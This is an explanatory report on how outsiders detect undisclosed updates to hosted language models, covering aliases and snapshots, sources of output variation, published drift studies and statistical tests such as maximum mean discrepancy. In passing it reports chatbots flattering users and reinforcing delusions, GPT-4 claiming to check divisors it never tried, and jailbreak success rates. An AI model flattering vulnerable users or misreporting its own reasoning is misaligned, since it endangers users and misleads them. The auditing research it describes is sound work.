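# Detecting undisclosed updates to AI models from outside

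## What is an undisclosed model update, and what would an outside check have to prove?

An undisclosed model update is a lasting change to a deployed AI system that alters its outputs and that the provider has not announced in a published notice naming the version and date. Most people and businesses that use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions or write code) don't have a copy of the model. They send text over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own machines and sends text back. The company can change the model or the software around it at any time, and a customer who sees only the replies may not notice.

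Regulators and business customers rely on the safety evaluations that developers publish for their models. Each evaluation describes one version of a model, so if the developer later changes that version, the evaluation may describe a system that nobody uses any longer. Researchers outside these companies have tried to detect such changes from the models' replies alone.

### How a request reaches a model

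A program uses a language model by sending a request to the provider's application programming interface (API), which is the entry point for other programs. The request contains text (the prompt), the name of a model and a few settings. An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one named model. A first-party provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, serves models it developed. An inference host, such as Together AI or Groq, serves models that others developed, so one openly released model may have many endpoints.

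Software usually sits between the address and the model. A router chooses which machine, and sometimes which model, handles the request. The provider may add a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see. Safety classifiers, smaller programs that look for forbidden content, may inspect the prompt, the reply or both. The model writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

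### Snapshots and aliases

A model name in a request can be a snapshot or an alias. The provider intends a snapshot, whose name often includes a date, to stay fixed to one version. The provider may point an alias at newer versions.

The name "deepseek-chat", on the API of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was an alias. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives this history for it:

| Date | Version behind "deepseek-chat" |
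|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |
| 24 July 2026 | date set for the end of the name |

A customer's program could have called "deepseek-chat" for two years, with no change to its own code, and received answers from eleven successive versions of the model. DeepSeek announced each version with a name and date, so these updates were disclosed even though the alias stayed the same. A newer alias, "deepseek-flash", works the same way and moved to a new version on 17 October 2026.

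The form of a model name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can be switched to a different model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a fixed snapshot. The name "deepseek-v4-flash" contains a version number, yet DeepSeek served three models under it within five months: a preview, a retrained version on 31 July 2026 and, after retiring that version, the newer V4.1 Flash.

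Providers also promise different things. Google tells developers that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change" and that it will give two weeks' notice by email before it moves a "latest" alias. OpenAI uses the alias "chat-latest" for the model in its chatbot, and moved it four times between late June and late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists only one identifier for the company's flagship model, the undated "gpt-6-astra".

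### The layers at which a system can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. A provider can also change them by quantization, which stores them at lower numerical precision. This makes the model cheaper to run and can shift its answers. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a low-precision format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights but does not publish the precision.

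The system layer around the model consists of the system prompt, safety classifiers, routing rules, tools such as web search, and the amount of computation the provider allows for each answer. A change to this layer can alter behavior considerably without any change to the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were later attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

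Pinning a model name gives limited protection against changes of this sort. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. Chauvin and colleagues would also count a change of graphics processors or of the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, if it systematically alters the outputs.

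Abraham and Bucknall's surface layer covers differences between the places where people use what looks like the same model, mainly a company's chatbot and its API. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek upgraded V4-Flash on the API but left its app and website unchanged. Anyone who tested the new model through the API that day would have learned nothing about the one in the app.

### When an update counts as undisclosed

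Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed update a "silent update." For scoring purposes, they count a change to a system or its behavior as silent when the provider has disclosed nothing that ties it to a particular named version and the date it took effect. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it includes changes a company forgot to announce as well as changes it hid. It also includes an unannounced change to a safety classifier, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

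Elsewhere, the same paper describes silent updates more loosely, as changes made without disclosure, a new version number or re-evaluation. The scoring definition is more useful because it separates whether an update was disclosed from whether it was tested.

A company can disclose a change to a model without changing the model's name. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, which changed their answers to questions about images. It kept the names but posted a dated entry that named both models and advised customers to rerun their own evaluations. Google's emailed notices are a less clear case of disclosure, because they reach customers but may not appear on a public page where an outsider could find them.

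### Why the gap matters

It can be hard to connect a published safety evaluation to the model now in service. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) gives safety scores by category for systems it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and as Abraham and Bucknall point out, the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

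Anthropic comes closer by stating in its Claude Opus 4.7 card that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But customers cannot confirm that the API's answers come from that snapshot with the same system prompt and classifiers. Abraham and Bucknall scored the disclosure practices of nine first-party providers and found none that lets an outsider connect the API's answers to the evaluated system.

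Undisclosed updates also cause problems for researchers, who cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has changed, and for businesses that build software on these services. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) lists what can go wrong for such businesses when the service changes: tasks fail more often, the model refuses requests it used to accept, or it returns data in a format that the next program cannot read. Developers can test a new version of an ordinary software library before choosing to adopt it, but a provider that updates a hosted model makes that choice for every customer at once.

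### Why the same question can get different answers

An outside check is difficult because an unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one of them. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2. The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, so the logprobs are about −0.22 for "Canberra" and −1.61 for "Sydney". Some endpoints return logprobs along with the text, so an observer can read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from many replies. Others do not, including OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra.

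Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software draws. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, then at temperature *T* the chance of drawing that token is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. In the example, a temperature of 1 leaves Canberra at 0.8. Lowering it to 0.5 raises Canberra to 0.94, and raising it to 2 brings Canberra down to 0.67. At zero the software takes the most probable token every time.

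Non-determinism is variation in the outputs or logprobs of an unchanged model, and random drawing is only one source of it. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the logprob of a given token fluctuated around its average. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small fluctuation can change which one ranks first. OpenAI lets customers set a seed, a number that fixes the random draw, but its *Advanced usage* guide describes the resulting outputs only as "(mostly) deterministic". Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, doesn't guarantee identical outputs either.

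A few trials can mislead. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. They ran each prompt only three to five times, through a website that shows no fixed version identifier. Chance could explain the result just as well, and they list ordinary randomness among the possible causes of such shifts.

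### Testing for a difference

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. Suppose a researcher asks the Australia question 100 times on Monday and 100 times on Friday, and gets "Canberra" 80 times and then 60 times. If nothing had changed, the probability of a gap at least that wide would be about 2 in 1,000, which is the p-value. The researcher chooses a significance level in advance, often 5 percent, and reports a change if the p-value is below it. If Friday's count had been 76, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about half the time, so the researcher would not report a change.

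A false alarm is a report of a change when none occurred. At a 5 percent threshold, one in twenty tests of an unchanged service will raise a false alarm, so a researcher who tests daily should expect about 18 a year. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

Power is the probability of detecting a change that did occur. If an update lowers the true rate at which a model answers "Canberra" from 80 to 70 percent, comparing 100 replies from before the update with 100 from after it will detect the change a little over a third of the time. With 500 replies on each side, the probability rises to about 95 percent. Smaller changes take more replies to detect, which costs more money.

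Under the formal definition that Chauvin and colleagues take from earlier work, two services are equal only if their replies have the same distribution for every possible prompt. A test can give good evidence of a difference, but because no researcher can try every prompt, a result of "no change found" applies only to the prompts tested.

### Three claims for an outside check

Three claims each need their own evidence: that the model changed, that the company changed it without telling anyone, and that nobody checked the change first.

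Two large enough sets of replies, compared with a sound test, can directly support the claim that a change happened. They do not reveal the cause, because new weights, a new filter and new hardware can all shift the replies. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to tell these causes apart.

To find out whether the provider disclosed a change, a researcher has to estimate when the replies shifted and look for a public notice that matches the date and the model. Some OpenAI responses include a "system_fingerprint" field, which OpenAI describes as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. This field can alert a customer to a change, but the provider supplies both it and the model name in the response, so an outsider can't rely on either to check the provider's claims.

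A model's replies can't show whether anyone reviewed an update before release, because an update that passed weeks of safety testing and one that an engineer pushed out overnight could produce identical replies. A public notice doesn't prove that a review took place either. OpenAI's entry on the image fix shows that the company declared the change, but it includes nothing about a safety review beforehand. A developer could also test an update thoroughly and never announce it. Confirming a review would require records such as an update register, in which the developer lists each update and the review it received.

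A single unexplained shift, if real, is enough to cast doubt on a provider's assurance that it declares every update. Confirming that assurance is harder, because a checker would have to know that the test had missed no updates and then find both a notice and a review for each one.

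## What did the first before-and-after studies of chatbots show?

The simplest way to look for a change in a model is to ask it the same questions on two dates and compare the answers. Researchers tried this in 2023, when many users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, believed its GPT-4 model had become worse. OpenAI denied it. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about these services, quoted Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI in June: "The API does not just change without us telling you." Willison pointed out that Kilpatrick had mentioned the API but not ChatGPT itself.

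### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's API offered both versions as snapshots, one from March and one from June. The first draft of the study covered four tasks: recognizing prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The authors later revised the number test and added more tasks. These are the main results for GPT-4 after the revision:

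| Task and measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, 1,000 numbers: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers": correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak: answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code: passed the tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
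| Questions needing several searches: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.)

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction. For example, it answered slightly more of the sensitive questions in June than in March. The jailbreak worked on it almost every time in both months.

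Some of the largest shifts came from small changes in format. The June version of GPT-4 put marks around its code that make a website display it as code, and those marks stopped the code from running. On the search questions, the March version often failed because its replies didn't follow the format that the surrounding software required. In one example it found the right answer, but the software returned only an error message. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, mainly because the June version capitalized the first letter.

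The study compared two snapshots with different names, so it measured drift between declared versions. It did not test Kilpatrick's claim, which would require querying one snapshot on two dates. The results show how much could change for a customer using an alias when OpenAI moved that alias to the next version.

### Behavior and capability

News of the study spread quickly, and many people took it as proof that GPT-4 had gotten worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the study's first draft contained no evidence of this. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs so much that developers do not repeat it. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, so developers do it regularly,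 and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behavior to vary over time while capabilities stayed much the same.

They then examined the two tasks on which GPT-4 had got worse. The code test counted only programs that ran exactly as the model wrote them, so a model that added formatting to make its code easier to read lost marks even if the code itself was correct.

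Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the number test was more serious. The first draft used 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4 scored 97.6 percent in March and 2.4 percent in June, but a model that called every number prime would have scored 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched from "composite" to "prime". In most cases, none of the models did the calculation. In one reply, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and said that none divided it, without trying any.

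Chen and colleagues addressed both points in their revision. When they stripped the formatting from the code and ran it again, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, whereas the first draft had reported a sharp drop. But the test had only 50 problems, so the difference was nine programs. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

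They also added composite numbers to the other test, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June. A model that always answers "composite" would score 50 percent on an evenly divided set, so the June result is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor described. The March result fits their account less well. If the revised set consisted of the original 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4 did as well on the primes as before, then the March version must have identified about 70 percent of the composites, whereas a model that always guessed "prime" would have identified none. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, which a model cannot spot from the last digit, and this may explain why they saw no ability to identify composites.

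Even so, the new results suggest that the change was mostly in GPT-4's behavior, specifically its response to the common instruction to reason step by step. The prompt for the number test included that instruction, but GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, and the average length of its answers fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Chen and colleagues also tried the happy-number task with and without the instruction. Without it, the June version did slightly better than the March version (32.0 against 27.0 percent). Adding it raised the March version's score to 83.6 percent but barely improved the June version's.

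Narayanan and Kapoor did not think this made the change harmless. A customer whose prompts stop working gains little from knowing that another prompt would still produce the right answer. Their argument about capability also applies only when a developer fine-tunes the same underlying model. A provider could instead replace that model with a smaller one or store its weights at lower precision, and either change could reduce capability.

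Willison also doubted that GPT-4 had declined, and thought the lack of release notes might matter more. The original interpretation has still persisted. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about research on language models in mental health care, cites the fall from 84 to 51 percent as a loss of accuracy without mentioning the dispute.

### Following one name over time

Researchers have to keep querying a fixed name to learn whether the service behind it changes. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *ChatLog* with "gpt-3.5-turbo", an alias that OpenAI moved to its latest version of the model. From 5 March 2023 they sent it the same 1,000 questions every day, three times each, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of random sampling. Once a month they also ran about 38,700 questions from 20 standard tests.

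Most of the monthly scores changed little. Between March and September, the score changed by more than 10 percent of its earlier value in only 10 of the 120 month-to-month comparisons, and nine of those were on tests of naming emotions or choosing emojis. The tenth was on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the score fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April and did not recover.

The daily questions gave a clearer picture. Tu and colleagues measured what share of the words in each answer also appeared in a reference answer. This figure stayed almost level for weeks at a time and then jumped. It averaged 0.282 until 23 March, about 0.296 from 24 March to 27 June, and 0.246 after that. To check whether chance could explain the jumps, they compared successive periods with a z-score:

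z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here *m* is the average daily score in a period, *s* is the standard deviation (how widely the daily scores spread around that average) and *n* is the number of days. The paper prints the formula without the squares, but its results require them. A z-score above 2.58 or below −2.58 would occur by chance about once in a hundred comparisons. The z-score was 17 for the March jump and −142 for the June jump.

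Tu and colleagues also compared the two halves of each later period and got z-scores of −1.0 and 0.16. These small scores matter as much as the large ones because they show that the method detected no significant change when the service appeared stable. The researchers linked the jumps to OpenAI's practice of moving the alias about two weeks after releasing a new version. OpenAI's June snapshots are dated 13 June, so a jump on 28 June fits.

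In a more recent study, *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, Wiese (2026) sent 240 fixed prompts to three services every week for ten weeks. Three trained raters scored the answers without knowing which service had produced them. One service stayed stable, one improved steadily and one got worse, with a statistically detected break in week 6. Wiese had registered the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a striking result.

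However, the study gives an outsider little to follow up. Wiese describes the services by type and names them only in a supplementary data file. He calls the decline unannounced but reports no search for a notice, and he assumes that such services have no public changelogs, although OpenAI and DeepSeek both publish one. Wiese also reports much less variation within a day than between weeks, but the evidence for this is unclear. The total of 7,200 answers works out to exactly one per prompt per week, which leaves no repeated answers from the same day to compare.

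### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger shift in how chatbots respond to people who seem to be losing touch with reality, a behavior that affects users' safety. In 20-turn conversations, a second language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who brought up conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. Graders counted negative behaviors, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

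In early October 2025 the researchers ran 14 of these conversations with "gpt-5-chat-latest" and compared them with conversations that an earlier project, SpiralBench, had run in mid-August from the same 14 opening prompts. The negative behaviors outweighed the positive ones by roughly ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

A change in the test itself, such as different behavior by the simulated user, could have caused such a reversal. This is less likely because Kirgis and colleagues made the same comparison for "chatgpt-4o-latest" and its results stayed about the same. They also used a dated snapshot of GPT-5 as the grader for both months. With only 14 conversations, the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is hard to attribute to chance.

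Kirgis and colleagues do not establish whether the update was undisclosed. The name "gpt-5-chat-latest" is an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using. Their timeline of ChatGPT in 2025 lists no update between the August launch and their October test, but they do not report checking OpenAI's release notes for one. They conclude that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" if the model can change the next day. That goes too far, since one of their two endpoints hardly changed.

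They also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied messages in by hand. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5 showed more on the website, but the gap was smaller. Testing only the API would therefore have overstated the problem for people who used ChatGPT-4o on the website.

### A claim about a dated snapshot

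A change to a dated snapshot would be more serious than a change to the model behind an alias. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that OpenAI silently updated the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" between May and June 2026.

Liu was studying how an AI judge's choices affect which strategies a program learns to use. The program has 11 strategies for answering a question, such as "solve step by step", each with a weight. In each round, it picks a strategy at random, with higher-weighted strategies more likely to be picked. Another model then writes one answer with that strategy and one with a standard strategy, and the judge, GPT-4o, chooses the better answer. The program raises the picked strategy's weight if it wins and lowers it by half as much if it loses.

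Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The measure is

γ = ‖w(A→B) − w(B)‖ / ‖w(B)‖

where w(B) is the list of weights after training on task type B alone, w(A→B) is the list after training on A and then B, and the double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. If γ is zero, the earlier training left no trace at all. In May, eight runs gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, with an average of 1.176. In June, eight runs of the same procedure all gave exactly zero. Liu calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation."

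A fault in Liu's setup is at least as plausible, and the paper doesn't rule it out. The program picks strategies at random, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights whichever model acts as judge. Eight exact zeros would make sense if the weights never moved, as would happen if the requests to the judge failed or the program could not read the replies. Liu does not report checking the June replies for errors. A separate GPT-4o experiment in the same paper gave zero for accuracy and zero for a measure of how unequal the weights were, so all 11 weights were the same. Liu discarded that result as a "data artifact".

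Exact zeros also turned up with other judges, in 83 percent of 30 runs with a model from Alibaba and 97 percent of 30 runs with one from DeepSeek. A silent update to GPT-4o can't explain those zeros.

Liu also sent the requests through a proxy service, api2d, rather than directly to OpenAI, and confirmed only that the model name was the same in both months. The proxy could have failed or passed the requests to a different model. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment again through another service, DMXAPI, with the same snapshot name, and the effect returned, with an average of 1.254 over five runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks.

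Liu's paper is not good evidence that OpenAI altered a dated snapshot. Liu describes a run through DMXAPI as a completed "official API replication", but says elsewhere that nobody attempted a replication through the official API. The statistical test (p < 0.0001) shows only that the May and June results differ, which is already clear from the eight zeros. To support the claim, Liu would need the judge's raw replies from June and a second model tested through the same proxy on the same days.

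### The uses and limits of benchmarks

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, can show which behavior changed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had stopped showing its reasoning and started putting marks around its code, and a customer can act on that information. Kirgis and colleagues found that a chatbot had become less likely to encourage delusions, which a regulator would want to know.

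Detecting changes depends on comparing individual answers as well as total scores. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June 2023, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed. The June version corrected many old mistakes and made about as many new ones.

Most of these studies lacked a good control, meaning a repeat of the test on an unchanged model. Chen and colleagues ran one for the opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers between the March and June versions, but when they asked the same version twice, it changed only 2.8 percent (March) or 7.0 percent (June). Without the repeat tests, readers could not tell how much of the 27 percent was ordinary randomness. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviewed several of these studies and found that none reported the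 smallest change it could detect.

The same gap makes it hard to interpret "no change" results. The medical study *AI in respiratory care* put 60 right-or-wrong questions to each of six chatbots on seven consecutive days and found no significant differences in accuracy between days. But if a chatbot's true accuracy had dropped overnight from 93 to 85 percent, comparing 60 answers from each day would have detected the drop only about three times in ten.

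Testing on only two dates also reveals little about when a change happened. Kirgis and colleagues can place the change they found only within the period of about seven weeks between their tests, which makes it difficult to match with a notice. Daily testing narrows that period, but someone has to pay for it and keep it going. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day for about $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

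*GardenBench* (2026), a newer attempt, tests models from seven companies daily, and the complete benchmark costs under $50 to run. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, the scores moved enough to change the ranking of the models. This is weak evidence of updates, because two models with similar scores can swap places by chance. Repeated runs would help distinguish updates from chance, but they would add to the cost, and Chauvin and colleagues already consider existing methods too expensive to run regularly across the many available endpoints. They say that most updates go unmonitored as a result.

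## How can a statistical test tell that the model behind an API has changed?

A benchmark score can stay the same even when a model's answers change, so researchers have built tests that compare the full text of the replies. These tests also work for tasks with no answer key, such as conversation or drafting.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) states the problem in a form that several later papers use. An auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects replies from a reference source and from the API, using the same settings for both. The reference has a distribution P, which gives the probability of every possible reply to each prompt, and the API has a distribution Q. The auditor has to decide from the samples alone whether P = Q.

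In the Australia example, the auditor could count how often each answer came up. Counting fails for longer text because there are too many possible replies. Llama-3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 128,000⁵⁰ possible replies of 50 tokens. A few hundred samples may not contain the same reply twice.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues get around this by measuring how similar the replies are. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the similarity of replies within each sample with the similarity of replies across the two samples. It needs a rule for scoring the similarity of two replies, called a kernel. The one that worked best is related to the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. It counts the positions at which they agree:

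k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

Here *y_i* is the character or token at position *i* of reply *y*, and the term in braces adds 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two replies to different prompts score zero. With *N* replies from each source, the estimate is

MMD = [Σ_PP k + Σ_QQ k] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ_PQ k / N²

Each of the first two sums runs over all ordered pairs of different replies within one sample, and the last runs over all pairs with one reply from each sample. The MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two sources have the same distribution, these averages should be about equal and the MMD should be close to zero.

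For example, suppose an auditor asks a model to name a three-letter animal, four times in May and four times in June:

| Month | Replies |
|---|---|
| May | cat, cat, cat, bat |
| June | cat, dog, dog, dog |

"Cat" and "bat" have the same letter in two positions, and neither has the same letter as "dog" in any position. The average similarity is 2.5 within May, 1.5 within June and 0.6875 between the months. The MMD is therefore 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.6875 = 2.625.

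To find out whether 2.625 is unusually large, the auditor can use a permutation test, which pools all eight replies and recomputes the MMD for every way of splitting them into two groups of four. If the model did not change, the month a reply came from makes no difference, so every split is equally likely. Of the 70 possible splits, 10 give an MMD of at least 2.625. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 0.14, and the auditor cannot report a change at the 5 percent level, even though "dog" has replaced most of the "cat" replies. With eight replies from each month in the same proportions, the p-value falls to 0.007.

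Real samples can be grouped in far too many ways to try them all, so a program randomly regroups the replies a few hundred times or more. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew 1,000 fresh pairs of samples from the reference and recorded how large the MMD became when nothing had changed. This method requires continued access to the reference.

The choice of kernel strongly affects how often the test detects a change. A kernel that counts only identical replies can detect any difference between P and Q if the samples are large enough. But in one comparison with 250 replies from each source, it detected a model stored at 4-bit precision only 5 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the Hamming kernel.

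A test that uses the Hamming kernel can miss some changes, because its MMD depends only on how often each character appears at each position. Suppose P replies "an" or "it" with equal probability, and Q replies "at" or "in" with equal probability. The true MMD between them is zero, even though they never give the same reply.

### Which changes the MMD test caught

Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves, so they knew the right answer. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, asked the models to continue each one, and collected an average of 10 replies per fragment from each source. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which changes a model's word choices slightly so that the provider can recognize its text later. Across these alterations, the median power was 77.4 percent, but the results varied widely between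 models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights, no more often than it falsely flagged the unaltered model.

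The choice of prompts also affected the results. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit weights every time with French fragments but only 11 percent of the time with English ones. Using more prompts, with the same number of replies to each, increased the test's power.

These figures come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only finished text, so an outsider often has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters reduced the power to detect 4-bit weights from 93 to 38 percent. Collecting 50 replies per prompt instead of 10 raised it to nearly 100 percent. At 2024 prices, a test with 10 replies per prompt cost less than $1, and one with 50 cost less than $5.

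Larger changes were easier to detect. When comparing characters, the test always detected a switch to a model from another family, such as from Llama to GPT-4o. It detected switches between two Llama models less often, 53 percent of the time in the worst case. It also detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97 percent of the time.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples and compared it with the original on the Wikipedia task. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were all code. An auditor may therefore detect an update without having guessed its subject.

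The test rarely detected a move from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, but customers may not want an alarm for that. When Gao and colleagues examined 31 commercial endpoints, they accepted either precision as faithful and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This rule avoids alarms over an accepted variation but somewhat reduces the test's power. They flagged 11 of the endpoints.

The same statistic can compare things other than text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to the tools a model chooses. Each choice comes from a short list, so a kernel that counts exact matches works well, and the MMD reduces to the squared distance between two lists of frequencies.

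### Comparing measurable features of the text

Another approach is to turn each reply into a number, such as its length in words, and compare the numbers from two dates. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, did this with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each possible length, the test finds the share of replies that are no longer than that, in both samples. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

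D = max_x |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where *F₁(x)* and *F₂(x)* are the shares of replies in the two samples with a value of at most *x*. If 60 percent of the earlier replies and 45 percent of the later ones have 100 words or fewer, D is at least 0.15. With 100 replies in each sample, D has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so this gap would not be enough. With 1,000 in each, about 0.06 is enough.

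Dima and colleagues tried simple features, such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters, along with scores for reading ease, vocabulary variety and positive or negative sentiment. Four scores came from a program that uses word lists to estimate qualities such as analytical thinking or honesty. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model, here the older GPT-2, predicts a text.

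One study compared samples of 8,800 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by five OpenAI models. Word count and the proportion of long words distinguished the models about as well as more elaborate features did. The frequency of common verbs was unreliable even with 22,000 texts from each model. The models ranged from a small one for simple tasks to GPT-3.5, so some of the differences between them were much larger than a typical update would cause.

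Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing on more days does. With 11 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43 percent. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 11 would need a p-value below about 0.45 percent.

A model may also change while an auditor is still collecting replies, so that the sample contains text from both versions. Dima and colleagues studied this by mixing texts from two OpenAI models and comparing collections in which the new model's share differed by a few percentage points. With 11,000 texts in each collection, they detected a 3-point difference from word count in 97 percent of comparisons, but never a 2-point difference.

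That cutoff is suspiciously sharp. A test at the 5 percent significance level should sometimes report a difference even between samples from the same source, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that the paired collections shared many of the same texts. Two fresh samples would differ by chance, so the real cutoff is probably less sharp.

The approach can also detect a change to the system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama-3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews: one with the original system prompt, one with an added line calling the model the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and one with an added line calling it the brightest and happiest. Both lines began with an instruction to ignore what followed. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the average fell from 0.584 with the original prompt to 0.420 with the sad line and 0.480 with the happy line. The test detected both changes with p-values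 below 10⁻²⁴, although a person reading a few reviews would be unlikely to notice either one.

This method needs only saved earlier replies, not a copy of the model. But it needs many of them. Dima and colleagues used between 3,000 and 22,000 texts in each of the two samples, compared with 250 for the basic MMD test.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

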